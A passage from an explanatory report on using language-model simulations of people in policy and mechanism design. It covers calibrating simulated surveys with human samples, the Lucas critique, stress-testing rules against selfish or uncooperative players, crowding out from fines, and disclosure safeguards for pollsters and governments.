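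Hullman and colleagues argue that no test of this kind can justify replacing people altogether. One common test is whether simulated people reproduce published findings. They describe a study of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people, and a model that produces effects nearly everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones.

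Even small errors can distort comparisons between groups if they cancel out in the average, as the errors for owners and renters did in the composting example. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, yet an analysis based on them was biased by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

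### Correcting the average

Statistical calibration doesn't require an accurate model. It needs real answers from a sample of people, and the model's predictions for those same people:

corrected average = simulated average for everyone + average of (real answer − predicted answer) in the sample

To apply this, the town picks 200 residents at random, gives each $100 and lets them contribute real money. They contribute $45 on average. The model had predicted an average of $60 for these 200, which was $15 too high. Subtracting $15 from the simulated average of $62 gives a corrected average of $47.

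The result is $47 rather than $45 because the model predicted that these 200 people would give $2 less on average than the town as a whole. By chance, the sample probably includes slightly too many of the kinds of people who give less, and the formula corrects for this.

The model's excess generosity cancels out. If it had added another $10 to every prediction, the simulated average would be $72 and the average prediction for the sample would be $70. The predictions for the sample would then be $25 too high, and the corrected average would still be $47. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) gives the general argument. Over many random samples, the last term in the formula averages to the true average minus the model's average prediction, so adding the model's average prediction leaves the true average.

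A survey of 200 people without a model would also be right on average, so the only reason to add the model is to make the estimate more precise. How much it helps depends on how much weight the model gets:

corrected average = $45 + λ × ($62 − $60)

A weight λ of 1 gives the $47 above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. If the simulated sample is so large that its random error is negligible, the variance of the estimate is

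(σ² − 2λρσs + λ²s²) / n

Here n is the number of real people, σ is the standard deviation of their answers, s is the standard deviation of the model's predictions, and ρ is the correlation between the two. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ/s, and it then equals σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. A survey without the model has a variance of σ²/n, so n people with the model are worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

people without it. With a correlation of 0.5, the town's 200 people are worth 200/0.75, or about 267. The table shows how this changes with the correlation, assuming that predictions vary as much as real answers do.

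| Correlation between predicted and real answers | 200 people are worth, with a weight of 1 | 200 people are worth, with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 556 |

When the weight is 1 and the correlation is 0.2, using the model is worse than ignoring it, because its predictions add more noise than information. The town should therefore estimate the best weight from its sample. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight in the table is also 0.5, which would make the town's estimate $46.

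With the correlation of 0.2 for digital twins, the town would save only eight interviews. Making simulated people more lifelike can help statistical calibration here only if it improves predictions of who gives more than whom. A prompt that made everybody $15 less generous would fix the uncorrected simulation but would not improve the corrected one.

The savings in real surveys have been small. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) simulated answers to questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Before correction, its four simulation methods were off by 35 to 86 percent on average. Correction with real answers from 100 people and the best weight reduced the average errors to between 3 and 5 percent.

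Nearly all of the correction's apparent success comes from the 100 people. With the model added, their answers were as informative as those of 101 to 107 people on average, and 114 in the best case. With a weight of 1, they were as informative as those of 57 to 68 people. Krsteski and colleagues also tested whether scarce human answers are better used to fine-tune the model or to correct it, and they recommend keeping most of them for the correction.

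Larger surveys show similar gains. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions in moral dilemmas made 10,000 human decisions as informative as 11,275 at most. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. Ordinary statistical predictions made the sample as informative as one about 7 to 12 percent larger, and language models improved it by less.

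A 10 percent saving could be worthwhile for a national health survey that costs millions of dollars. It probably wouldn't be for the flood fund, because the town has to recruit enough people to measure the model's errors, and those people may be enough to answer its question without the model.

The correction also assumes that the 200 residents and the simulated ones represent the same population, or that the town knows how to reweight them. If only public-spirited residents agree to take part, the model will look more accurate than it is. The town also can't use the same residents both to choose its prompt and to measure the error, because a prompt chosen to match their gifts would fit them better than it fits anyone else.

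The human data must also record what people do, not only what they say they would do. For tax evasion or false claims, the data would have to come from audits or from a task with money at stake.

The human sample also has to be large enough. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) concludes that no single sample size is enough for every case, because the size needed depends on factors such as the response rate, how much answers vary and which groups the researcher cares about. Even when all the assumptions hold, a single sample can differ from the population by chance. If gifts have a standard deviation of $30, the average of 200 gifts has a margin of error of about $4.

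Finally, the formula corrects an average without changing the simulated people. Subtracting $15 from every gift would leave the residents as similar to each other as before. It would not turn some of them into free riders, or show how the others would react to free riders in the second year. When simulated people respond to each other, an error in the first round changes what everybody does afterwards, and correcting the final average can't show what would have happened without that error.

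### When the rule changes

Human data is hardest to use as a correction for rules that nobody has lived under yet. In the earlier example of a town that pays $1,000 grants, checks were worth their cost if more than 15 percent of ineligible people would cheat without them. The simulated share was 5 percent, but the real share was 30 percent.

Suppose the town currently checks claims. Its records show that 6 percent of ineligible people try to cheat anyway, while the simulation predicts 1 percent under the same checks. The town adds the missing 5 points to the simulation's forecast for a rule without checks, raising the forecast from 5 to 10 percent. This is still below 15 percent, so the town drops the checks, and 30 percent of ineligible people cheat.

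The correction was right for the old rule but failed when the checks ended, because people who had been afraid of getting caught changed their behaviour. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. A pattern in past behaviour partly reflects the policy in force at the time, so it may not continue once the policy changes.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that when people notice policy differing systematically from what they had expected, they revise their beliefs about what the government will do and adjust their behavior, so estimates from past data no longer describe them. The paper adds that this may matter less for small, short-lived changes, because the public may take a long time to notice them. If the town went from checking every claim to checking 95 percent of them, its correction might stay fairly accurate,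 but news that it had stopped checking altogether would spread quickly.

Unlike a formula fitted to past data, a language model can simulate a claimant who reads the new rule and responds to it, though the response may be wrong. The 5-point correction doesn't adjust to the new rule, because it measures only how wrong the simulation was under the old one. To correct the forecast for the new rule, the town would need data from people living under it, for instance from a trial in one district.

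Changing the prompt to fit behaviour under existing conditions carries the same risk. Li and Ji found that the prompt that best matched people who had seen no climate message made most predictions of the messages' effects less accurate.

Economists usually respond to the Lucas critique by modelling what should stay the same when policy changes, such as how much people dislike risk. There is some evidence that this works. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), economic models of how people choose between gambles carried over to new settings more reliably than two flexible machine-learning methods. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that the flexible methods did better within a single setting, and that the economic models had the advantage only when the new gambles differed from the old ones. The 2025 paper also describes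 a 2019 finding that models built on economic theory produced better recommendations about cash grants to families in new places.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, apply this idea to prompts. Suppose people in a $20 dictator game give between $6 and $9. The prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" would reproduce this, but it makes no sense in a $5 game. "You are self-interested but fair" might work in both, and perhaps in a public goods game. Testing the prompts on data held back from the $20 game would not reveal this difference, so researchers have to test them on another game.

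Researchers used human data to correct a simulation of a game in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Asking for 19 is best if the other player asks for 20, but if the other player has thought of that and asks for 19, 18 is best. The researchers wrote prompts for players who think different numbers of steps ahead, then found the mix of these prompts that best matched data from fewer than 200 people. In four new versions of the game, this mix cut the prediction error by 53 to 73 percent compared with a model without such prompts. Prompts based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one version but failed on others.

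For a larger test, Manning and Horton combined different payoffs, ranges and bonus rules to define 883,320 new games, picked 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the model without instructions did, and 1.38 times as much as the standard game-theory prediction did. Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, this result should hold on average for all 883,320, but it may not hold for other kinds of games. Each person also played only once, so the test didn't measure how people act after somebody exploits them.

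Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to this problem in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They built behavioural profiles, which describe how a person acted in an earlier experiment rather than their age or job. A language model read each person's record, scored traits from 0 to 10 and cited evidence for each score. For example, a player who gave 20, 20 and 18 tokens, then 4 after two others gave nothing, might score 8 for withdrawing when others behave badly. The researchers then gave the profiles to another model, which played the games.

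The researchers used one set of experiments to choose the most useful traits, then tested those traits on different people playing under different rules. On their scale, a score of 0 is as good as an uninformed guess, and 100 is as close as a second group of real people would typically come.

| Type of game | No description | Best ready-made personas | Best single trait | All traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
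| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Three-player bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Requests for money | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

In public goods games, the tendency to withdraw when others behave badly was the trait that improved the simulation's accuracy most. This fits the earlier finding that simulated players, unlike real ones, often keep contributing while others free-ride. Other plausible traits, such as how often a player rewards others, made the simulation less accurate.

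The public goods result is the most encouraging for policy. It covered 250 games under 40 sets of rules that the researchers hadn't used to choose the trait, and they compared the simulated and real results separately for each set. The money-request games, from Manning and Horton's collection, gave a less useful result. The 73.5 for these games comes from pooling those with the same type of bonus. When Na and colleagues compared the choices game by game, the model did better with no profile. The profiles had reproduced the overall mix of requests without matching them to the right games, and a designer choosing between rules needs to know which behaviour each rule leads to.

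Profiles also transferred poorly between different types of game. When the researchers used the best trait from the money-request games to simulate public goods games, the score fell to −68.0, far worse than with no profile. A city might make a similar mistake if it used people's behaviour in a recycling scheme to simulate how they would report their income.

Even within public goods games, Na and colleagues tested only some kinds of rule change. They used profiles only from earlier games that matched the new one in whether players could talk, reward or punish. Their test therefore shows that profiles can still predict behavior when features such as group size or the return on contributions change. It doesn't show whether profiles of people who had always faced punishment would predict what those people do once punishment is removed, which the town needed to know before it dropped its checks.

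## How can a rule be designed and stress-tested for less cooperative people?

The town that pays $1,000 grants can't observe how claimants behave when unchecked until it stops checking some of them. Until then, it can look for a rule that works even if people are less honest than the simulation suggests. It can also test other rules on simulated people designed to be less cooperative than the usual ones. Both methods have drawbacks, and a rule designed for selfish people may even make people more selfish.

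### Rules that need little goodwill

The second-price auction works without goodwill from bidders, because an honest bid is each bidder's best choice whatever the others do. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy, and call a rule strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. Small changes to a rule can destroy this property. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, point out that the second-price auction loses it if the seller reveals each bid before the next person bids. Suppose Ana, who values a painting at $50, has to bid first, and Ben plans to bid $45 if she bids $50 and nothing if she bids less. Ana would pay $45 if she bid honestly, but would get the painting for nothing if she bid $49.

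Strategy-proof rules can also be wasteful. Hoshino and colleagues cite a finding that about 5 percent of students in New York's school match, which used deferred acceptance, could have moved to a school they preferred without harming any other student. In voting, requiring strategy-proofness limits the choice of rules. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule lets any of three or more options win, it can be strategy-proof only if one voter decides everything.

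People also don't always realise that honesty is their best choice. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 17 percent of graduating medical students said they had misreported their preferences in a matching system where doing so almost never helps. Simulated people are a poor guide to this problem. In one strategy-proof procedure, applicants rank the places, and a program takes the applicants in random order and gives each one the highest-ranked place still available on their list. Hoshino and colleagues found that models ranked the places truthfully 99 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 percent for people in earlier experiments with different instructions.

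Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard for rules that people can easily understand. A rule meets it if, whenever a person could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. An ascending (clock) auction meets this standard. Suppose Ana values a painting at $50. While the price is below $50, she gets nothing if she leaves, and she can't do worse than nothing if she plans to stay until $50. A sealed second-price auction doesn't meet the standard, because a bid of $55 might win the painting for $20, while an honest bid of $50 might lose it. Honesty is still best, but to see this Ana has to compare the two bids for each amount that her rivals might bid.

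Li tested the idea on 144 people in groups of four. In one game, they either took turns choosing from four small cash prizes or submitted ranked lists, which a computer used to take their turns for them. Everyone should have ranked the prizes by value, but 36 percent of the list games ended with the wrong allocation, compared with 7 percent of the turn-taking games. With 404 new participants and prizes twelve times as large, the figures were 40 and 8 percent. Prices were also closer to the theoretical ones in ascending auctions than in sealed auctions, although researchers who later repeated this comparison attributed nearly all of the difference to the feedback bidders received.

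Such rules also require less trust in the organiser. In a sealed second-price auction, a dishonest seller who sees Ana's bid of $50 could invent a rival bid of $49. If she suspects this, she has good reason to bid less. A seller could plant a false bidder in an ascending auction too, but Ana's best plan would still be to stay in until the price reached $50.

For a single item, this extra simplicity doesn't make the outcome worse. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) notes that an ascending auction still gives the item to the person who values it most. In more complicated problems, requiring this simplicity can limit what a rule achieves. Li proved that no obviously strategy-proof rule can reproduce top trading cycles, a standard procedure for exchanging items such as houses, with three or more people. When a seller has several items that can substitute for each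 other and buyers' values are independent, a simple rule can guarantee at least half of the greatest possible benefit on average. *On the approximation guarantee of obviously strategyproof mechanisms* (2018) reports that, on several problems, one family of these rules does quite poorly compared with ordinary strategy-proof rules.

A rule can also fail because its designer misjudged what people believe about each other. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, Ana's bid depends on what she expects her rivals to bid, so a seller who misjudges her expectations may choose the wrong auction. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) asked which goals a planner can achieve whatever people believe. In many settings, these are exactly the goals the planner can achieve with a rule that makes honesty each person's best choice, even after they learn everyone else's information,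 provided the others are honest too. This is true if the planner wants one particular outcome in each situation or can pay or charge people any amount. It can fail if the payments have to add up to zero, as in a club that can only move money between its members.

*Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) describes an example by Carroll and Segal, in which a seller doesn't know whether the buyers will later resell the item among themselves. A buyer might bid low, hoping to buy the item cheaply from the winner. Carroll and Segal found an auction in which bidders report their true values however the resale works. If the bidders' values are independent, no other auction guarantees the seller more revenue. But a seller who knew that nobody would resell could sometimes earn more from a different auction.

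Some rules rely on only a little goodwill, which a designer can replace with a small payment. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Russian school of research that often assumes benevolence, meaning that people who are indifferent between several actions choose the one that is best for the organiser. Suppose a town pays a resident $40 to clear a drain, and the work takes time he values at exactly $40. A benevolent resident would do it, but another might not bother. If the town paid $41, both would have a reason to do it.

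The grant scheme would still be open to false claims without checks. A bidder who exaggerates how much she wants a painting may have to pay for it, but an ineligible person who claims a grant risks nothing if nobody checks. The town therefore needs to ask for evidence, penalize false claims or use a different scheme.

### Adding free riders until the ranking changes

If a rule relies on goodwill, a stress test can show how much. The designer compares it with a rival rule in the ordinary simulated population, then replaces 5 percent of the population at a time with selfish players, comparing the rules again after each step until their ranking changes. In a simple game, the selfish players can be programs that always give nothing instead of language models.

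In the earlier choice between a voluntary pot and a compulsory levy, each player ends up with $28 under the levy. Under the pot, the average player ends up with $20 plus the average gift. If free riders replace a share s of the simulated players and the others still give $10 each, the average gift is $10(1 − s), so the levy is better once s is more than 20 percent.

Real people would probably react to the free riders. Suppose each of the other players gives $4 plus 60 cents for every dollar of the average gift. With no free riders, they still give $10 each. With free riders, the average gift is

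average gift = 4(1 − s) / (1 − 0.6(1 − s))

| Share of free riders | Average result with the pot, if others still give $10 | Average result with the pot, if others react | Result with the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30.00 | $30.00 | $28 |
| 10% | $29.00 | $27.83 | $28 |
| 20% | $28.00 | $26.15 | $28 |
| 30% | $27.00 | $24.83 | $28 |

The ranking now changes when about 9 percent of people are free riders. About 30 percent of Fischbacher and colleagues' participants were free riders, so the designer should choose the levy in either case. If the ranking had changed at 60 percent, the pot would have looked fairly safe.

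A designer who added free riders to a population of language models could miss this reaction, so it would be better to base the other players' behaviour on human data, as Na and colleagues did with their profiles.

### Players who look for an advantage

Under more complicated rules, people can be selfish in subtler ways than giving nothing. To find these ways, a designer can train a program to earn as much as possible for itself and compare its earnings with those of an honest player. If the program never gains more than $5 by cheating, the rule can work without much goodwill. If it finds a way to gain $5,000, some real people will probably find it too. The designer should then train the other players as well, since a trick may stop working once everybody uses it. The simulated workers in *The AI Economist* found their way of avoiding tax through this kind of training. But finding no trick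 doesn't prove that the rule is safe, because the training may have missed one.

The program can't find a form of cheating that the simulation doesn't allow, so the designer also has to add opportunities to cheat. To make lying possible, the simulation has to keep the facts separate from what people report. In a tax simulation, for example, each worker could learn its true income, fill in a tax return and face a random audit.

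Colluding bidders need a private way to communicate and, often, a way to pay each other. Suppose Ana values a painting at $50, Ben at $40 and Cara at $20. In an honest second-price auction, Ana wins and pays $40. If Ben agrees to bid nothing, she pays only $20 and can give him $10 of the $20 she saves. An ascending auction has the same weakness. Obviously strategy-proof rules guarantee that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members, but only if the members can't pay each other. Li acknowledges that his theory leaves out what happens after an auction, when one bidder could pay another or throw a brick through his window.

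False identities are a problem for rules that give every person an equal share. In the public goods game, a free rider ended with $35 when the three other players gave $10 each. If he registers a second, imaginary player, the doubled pot of $60 is split five ways instead of four. He collects two shares of $12 and ends with $44, while each of the others ends with $22 instead of $25. Under a rule that paid players in proportion to their gifts, the imaginary player would receive nothing. A simulation in which each person has one account would not show this difference between the rules.

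### Searching the law for loopholes

A search for loopholes doesn't need simulated people. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) searched for ways an international company could legally avoid tax. They translated selected laws into code and defined three actions the company could take: create a subsidiary, license a patent to another part of the company, or transfer ownership of the patent. Their program then generated many sequences of these actions and calculated the after-tax profit from each.

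The imaginary company could earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. It could also open a subsidiary in Bermuda, where it did no business. The researchers selected the plans that earned money in all four countries and ranked them by profit. These plans involved the same real business, so ideally they would have been about equally profitable under the law. Instead, profits fell in sharp steps, with some plans much more profitable than others.

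Fratrič and colleagues then looked for laws that the most profitable plans used unusually often. Two were Dutch provisions on low-tax places such as Bermuda. Both were part of the Dutch sandwich, a well-known scheme that companies had used to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

The result is promising, but the scheme was already famous, and the researchers had chosen which laws and actions to include. Finding an unknown loophole in an entire tax code would be much harder. The search also assumes that the company follows the law, so it can reveal tax avoidance but not false accounts. It shows only how much a company could gain from a loophole, not how many companies would use it.

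### Personas built to be uncooperative

Some rules depend on conversation, so a simple selfish program can't test them. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an attempt to simulate more difficult customers for testing AI customer service agents. The researchers began with a program that generated terse, sceptical, frustrated or vague personas. Each persona talked to an agent, and the researchers measured 19 features of the conversation, such as the length of the customer's messages and how often the customer pushed back.

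They scored the personas on how human each conversation looked and on how well the set covered the variety among real customers. For customer service, the human data were 495 conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected. A language model then rewrote the persona-generating program to raise the scores, and they repeated this process up to 70 times. The table shows the final scores for retail tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

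| | Looks human | Covers human variety |
|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary simulated customers | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Personas written from a single prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Personas after repeated revision | 0.78 | 0.60 |

These scores partly reflect what the researchers had optimised, so they also had 16 people judge 87 conversations without knowing who the customers were. The judges thought the customer was human 80.4 percent of the time for the revised personas, 80.0 percent for real people and 46.5 percent for ordinary simulated customers.

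In a further test, 36 people had 239 live chats with two versions of an agent. The version whose training included the revised personas completed 36.4 percent of the tasks, compared with 29.5 percent for the version trained only on ordinary simulated customers. It also did something the customer didn't want in 10.2 percent of its chats, compared with 18.6 percent for the other version. The difficult personas therefore seem to have prepared the agent for some real customer behavior.

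The table also suggests that just asking a model for difficult people is not enough. Across the airline and retail tasks combined, personas from a single prompt reacted to the agent's mistakes even less realistically than ordinary simulated customers did, scoring 33 percent compared with 54 percent. The personas may have overreacted, but the score doesn't show whether they did. The revised program gave more specific instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time.

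These customers were difficult to talk to, but they weren't necessarily selfish or dishonest. A prompt that says "you are selfish" may have similar problems, especially since models play egoists less convincingly than good characters. The simulated person might cheat at every opportunity, even when it would lose them money, or might announce a plan that a real cheat would hide. A designer could use the same repeated revision to create more realistic cheats, but would need records of real cheating to compare them with.

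Even if the simulated cheats were perfectly realistic, the designer would still have to decide how many to include. The share of people who cheat depends on the reward, the chance of getting caught and what others are doing. It's therefore safer to vary the share and see when the ranking of rules changes than to choose one number and treat the result as a forecast.

### When a penalty makes people behave worse

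An experiment in Haifa, Israel, suggests that a rule that works for selfish people won't always work even better for everyone else, so designing for selfish people may be less cautious than it seems. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. They removed the fine twelve weeks later. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

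| | Centres with the fine | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. A common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to see the extra time as a service they could buy. It was also cheap, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Economists call this effect crowding out, because the payment replaces a moral reason for behaving well.

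Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation that doesn't involve goodwill. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared a serious penalty, such as losing their child's place. When the centre introduced a small fine, they could conclude that nothing worse would happen. They would still have believed this after the fine ended, which would explain why they kept coming late. Entirely selfish parents could have reacted this way. If this explanation is right, a simulation of selfish parents would go wrong because the simulated parents already knew the penalties, not because they were selfish.

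The result may also not apply widely. Only six centres had the fine, and Gneezy and Rustichini note that a very large fine would presumably have stopped parents from coming late. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) described a similar situation to people in an online survey. They found that a fine reduced how late people expected to be, but didn't find the expected change in their moral judgments of lateness. However, the participants only predicted their own behaviour, while the parents in Haifa actually had to leave work and collect a child.

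The economist Samuel Bowles makes a more general argument in *The Moral Economy* (2016). The philosopher David Hume had advised people who design governments to treat every man as a knave. Bowles argues that this is safe only if incentives leave people's moral motives unchanged:

total effect = effect on self-interest + effect on goodwill

A fine normally gives selfish people a reason to behave better. But if it also suggests that the authorities distrust everyone, or that misbehaviour is acceptable for a price, the loss of goodwill may outweigh the gain. Incentives can also strengthen goodwill, for instance by assuring honest people that others won't exploit them, so Bowles doesn't conclude that governments should abandon incentives.

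A rule designed for selfish people can also fail even if it doesn't reduce people's goodwill. Koster and colleagues designed a rule with selfish players in 2022, and it did worse with real people because they had never reacted the way those players did.

### Comparing rules over a range of populations

Designers can avoid Hume's assumption by comparing rules over a range of populations, from mostly honest to mostly selfish. But this doesn't by itself detect crowding out. Suppose a designer had tested the Haifa fine on simulated groups with different shares of selfish parents, all of whom knew the penalties. The fine would have given selfish parents more reason to arrive on time and other parents no less, so lateness would have fallen or stayed the same in every group. A simulation can detect crowding out only if the rule can change people's motives.

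The town can do this for its grants by considering a third option, which is to check one claim in ten and fine cheats $2,000. Each false claim then costs the town $700 on average. If the checks cost $6,000, the town's total loss is

loss = $6,000 + 400 × $700 × share who cheat

The table compares these partial checks with no checks and with full checks, which cost $60,000 and stop all false claims. In the "honest town," 5 percent of ineligible people would cheat without checks, and in the "less honest town," 30 percent would. In the last row, the partial checks offend people and lead another 20 percent of them to cheat.

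| | Loss in honest town | Loss in less honest town |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Full checks | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| One in ten, no crowding out | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| One in ten, with crowding out | $76,000 | $146,000 |

Partial checks are never worse than no checks unless there is crowding out, which makes them the worst option in both towns. Crowding out doesn't affect full checks, because they stop false claims however people feel about them. It is therefore most dangerous when a penalty is too weak to control selfish people but strong enough to offend everyone else.

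The table also shows why a town shouldn't choose a rule by its worst case alone. A town that did so would choose full checks, with a loss of $60,000. But if it were 90 percent sure that it was the honest town, having no checks would cost it $30,000 on average. The town might still prefer full checks if it couldn't afford to lose $120,000, but it should know how much they would add to its average loss.

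*Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) argues that worst-case tests often rule out too few rules, because several can be equally good in the worst case. It proposes further tests that consider small departures from the worst case. In one standard problem, where a seller designs options for buyers with different tastes, only one rule passes the strictest test, and it is efficient. If several rules protect a town equally well from the most dishonest population, the town could choose between them by testing them on less extreme populations.

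The range should come from human evidence, such as audits, paid experiments and records of similar schemes. Simulated people may be especially unreliable for predicting crowding out. Metcalf and colleagues noted in 2019 that other works had cited the Haifa study more than 2,000 times, so a language model playing a late parent may just repeat its famous result. The town could instead try partial checks on real claimants in one randomly chosen district. It should keep the trial small because any harm could outlast it; late arrivals in Haifa had still not fallen four weeks after the fine ended.

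## What safeguards should apply when governments use simulated people?

Town officials who have already simulated a grant scheme may see little reason to pay for a trial in one district as well, since the simulation is cheaper and faster and may have given the answer they wanted. How much protection the public needs against such shortcuts depends on what the government uses simulated people for. The documented official uses so far are fairly modest.

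### Testing a message or testing a rule

The clearest example is Echo, an app that Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built to test draft announcements. GovTech describes it in *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026). An official pastes in a draft, and AI personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans react to it. The personas draw on transcripts of real focus groups, which are small discussions that researchers hold to learn what people think. Echo also checks pictures. GovTech cites a British government lockdown poster from 2021 that showed women cleaning and teaching children while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The government withdrew it within days.

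GovTech tried Echo on a sample announcement of $2 billion for a scheme that pays part of the cost when employers raise low wages. A persona representing small-business owners objected to the cost, regulation and staffing problems. Another, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change once the funding ended after three years. Officials could answer the first persona by explaining the help for employers more clearly, but better wording wouldn't answer the second, whose question was about the policy itself.

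Neither persona had to decide whether to raise anyone's wages. A test of the scheme itself would need simulated employers who make that decision and who can claim money for raises they had planned anyway. If Echo's personas are too nice, officials may miss a few complaints, which a real focus group could still bring up. But officials could badly underestimate what the scheme will cost if the simulated employers are too honest.

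GovTech treats the personas' reactions as hypotheses and wants officials to use them to prepare for focus groups, not as a reason to hold fewer of them. Disagreements between personas also need checking with real people, because Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

There is less evidence that governments use simulated people to choose rules. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to predict reactions to policies, but doesn't name any. Qu suggests simulating changes to immigration policy, such as halving visas for skilled workers, because a real experiment could do great harm. This is only a proposal, as is his idea of simulating school choice.

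Some companies already rely on simulated people for larger decisions. Simile, founded by Stanford researchers, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. According to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026), the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's digital twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims 85 to 99 percent accuracy, but a twin that answers questions accurately may still be wrong about whether a patient will take the pills.

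The polling company Gallup is testing Simile's method with simulated twins of about 1,000 members of its American panel. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, promise that Gallup won't use simulated answers in its published population estimates and will never present them as human. It may use them to try out survey questions or suggest hypotheses. The early results were good enough for Gallup to continue, particularly on questions close to the original interview topics. Gallup is now measuring how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from those topics and as the interviews get older. Governments need to know this too, because the interviews often won't have covered a new policy.

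### When may a political party use simulated voters?

Political campaigns tried simulated focus groups early. Marginal Revolution's *Using AI in politics* (2023) quotes a strategist who asked simulated swing voters about Donald Trump running again and thought their answers were indistinguishable from those of real voters. But a simulated voter can sound real even if the simulation includes too many or too few people who share that view.

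Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose conditions for using such groups. A party that wants to learn how voters form their views by talking to each other always needs real people. Simulated participants agree too readily, drift away from their assigned characters and leave out minority opinions. A party that only wants to compare messages may use simulated voters, but it needs better evidence as the stakes rise:

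| Stakes | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Making a rough shortlist of messages | Personas made from a prompt alone |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Drafting answers to common questions | Simulated voters based on real data, with a quick check against real people where possible |
| Costly or far-reaching decisions | Buying advertisements | Simulated voters checked against real people, then a human test before launch |

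Novelli and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary party that has three messages for swing voters. Message A does best in the simulation, but Message B gets the strongest response from real voters, so the party chooses B. It then simulates an opponent attacking B, finds that the cost is a weak point, rewrites the message and tests it on real people again. The results are invented, so the example explains the procedure but isn't evidence that it works. In Karpas (2026), *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Novelli adds that a party should never base a decision about entering an alliance on simulated groups.

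A government could use the same table for its leaflets, but the table could falsely reassure officials about a rule. Personas based on thousands of focus-group transcripts would count as well grounded, even though few people tell a focus group that they would make a false claim.

Novelli and colleagues would ban some uses however accurate the simulation. They would not let a party simulate another party's voters to design attacks on that party, or use simulated people to find messages that discourage certain groups from voting or to perfect disinformation. Governments would need similar limits. An agency trying to save money could use simulated claimants to find the wording that discourages as many eligible people as possible from applying, and a more accurate simulation would make this abuse more effective.

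### What pollsters must disclose

The news site Axios once reported Aaru's findings about public trust in doctors and nurses. Aaru is another company that sells simulated populations, and it later emerged that it had not surveyed anybody, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *AI use needs a cautionary pause when it comes to public opinion*.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) now has rules against this kind of confusion. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which its members amended in June, simulated people are not "participants", and researchers may not call simulated data a "poll" or "survey". They must also disclose how they generated the answers and whether a human checked them.

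An AAPOR task force had recommended these disclosures a month earlier. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, consider simulated respondents the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. (Marlar, who co-chaired the task force, also works on Gallup's tests.) They encourage researchers to publish further details, including the exact model version, prompts, settings, dates and code. Companies often update models unannounced, so without these details nobody could tell whether a different result came from a change in the prompt or the model.

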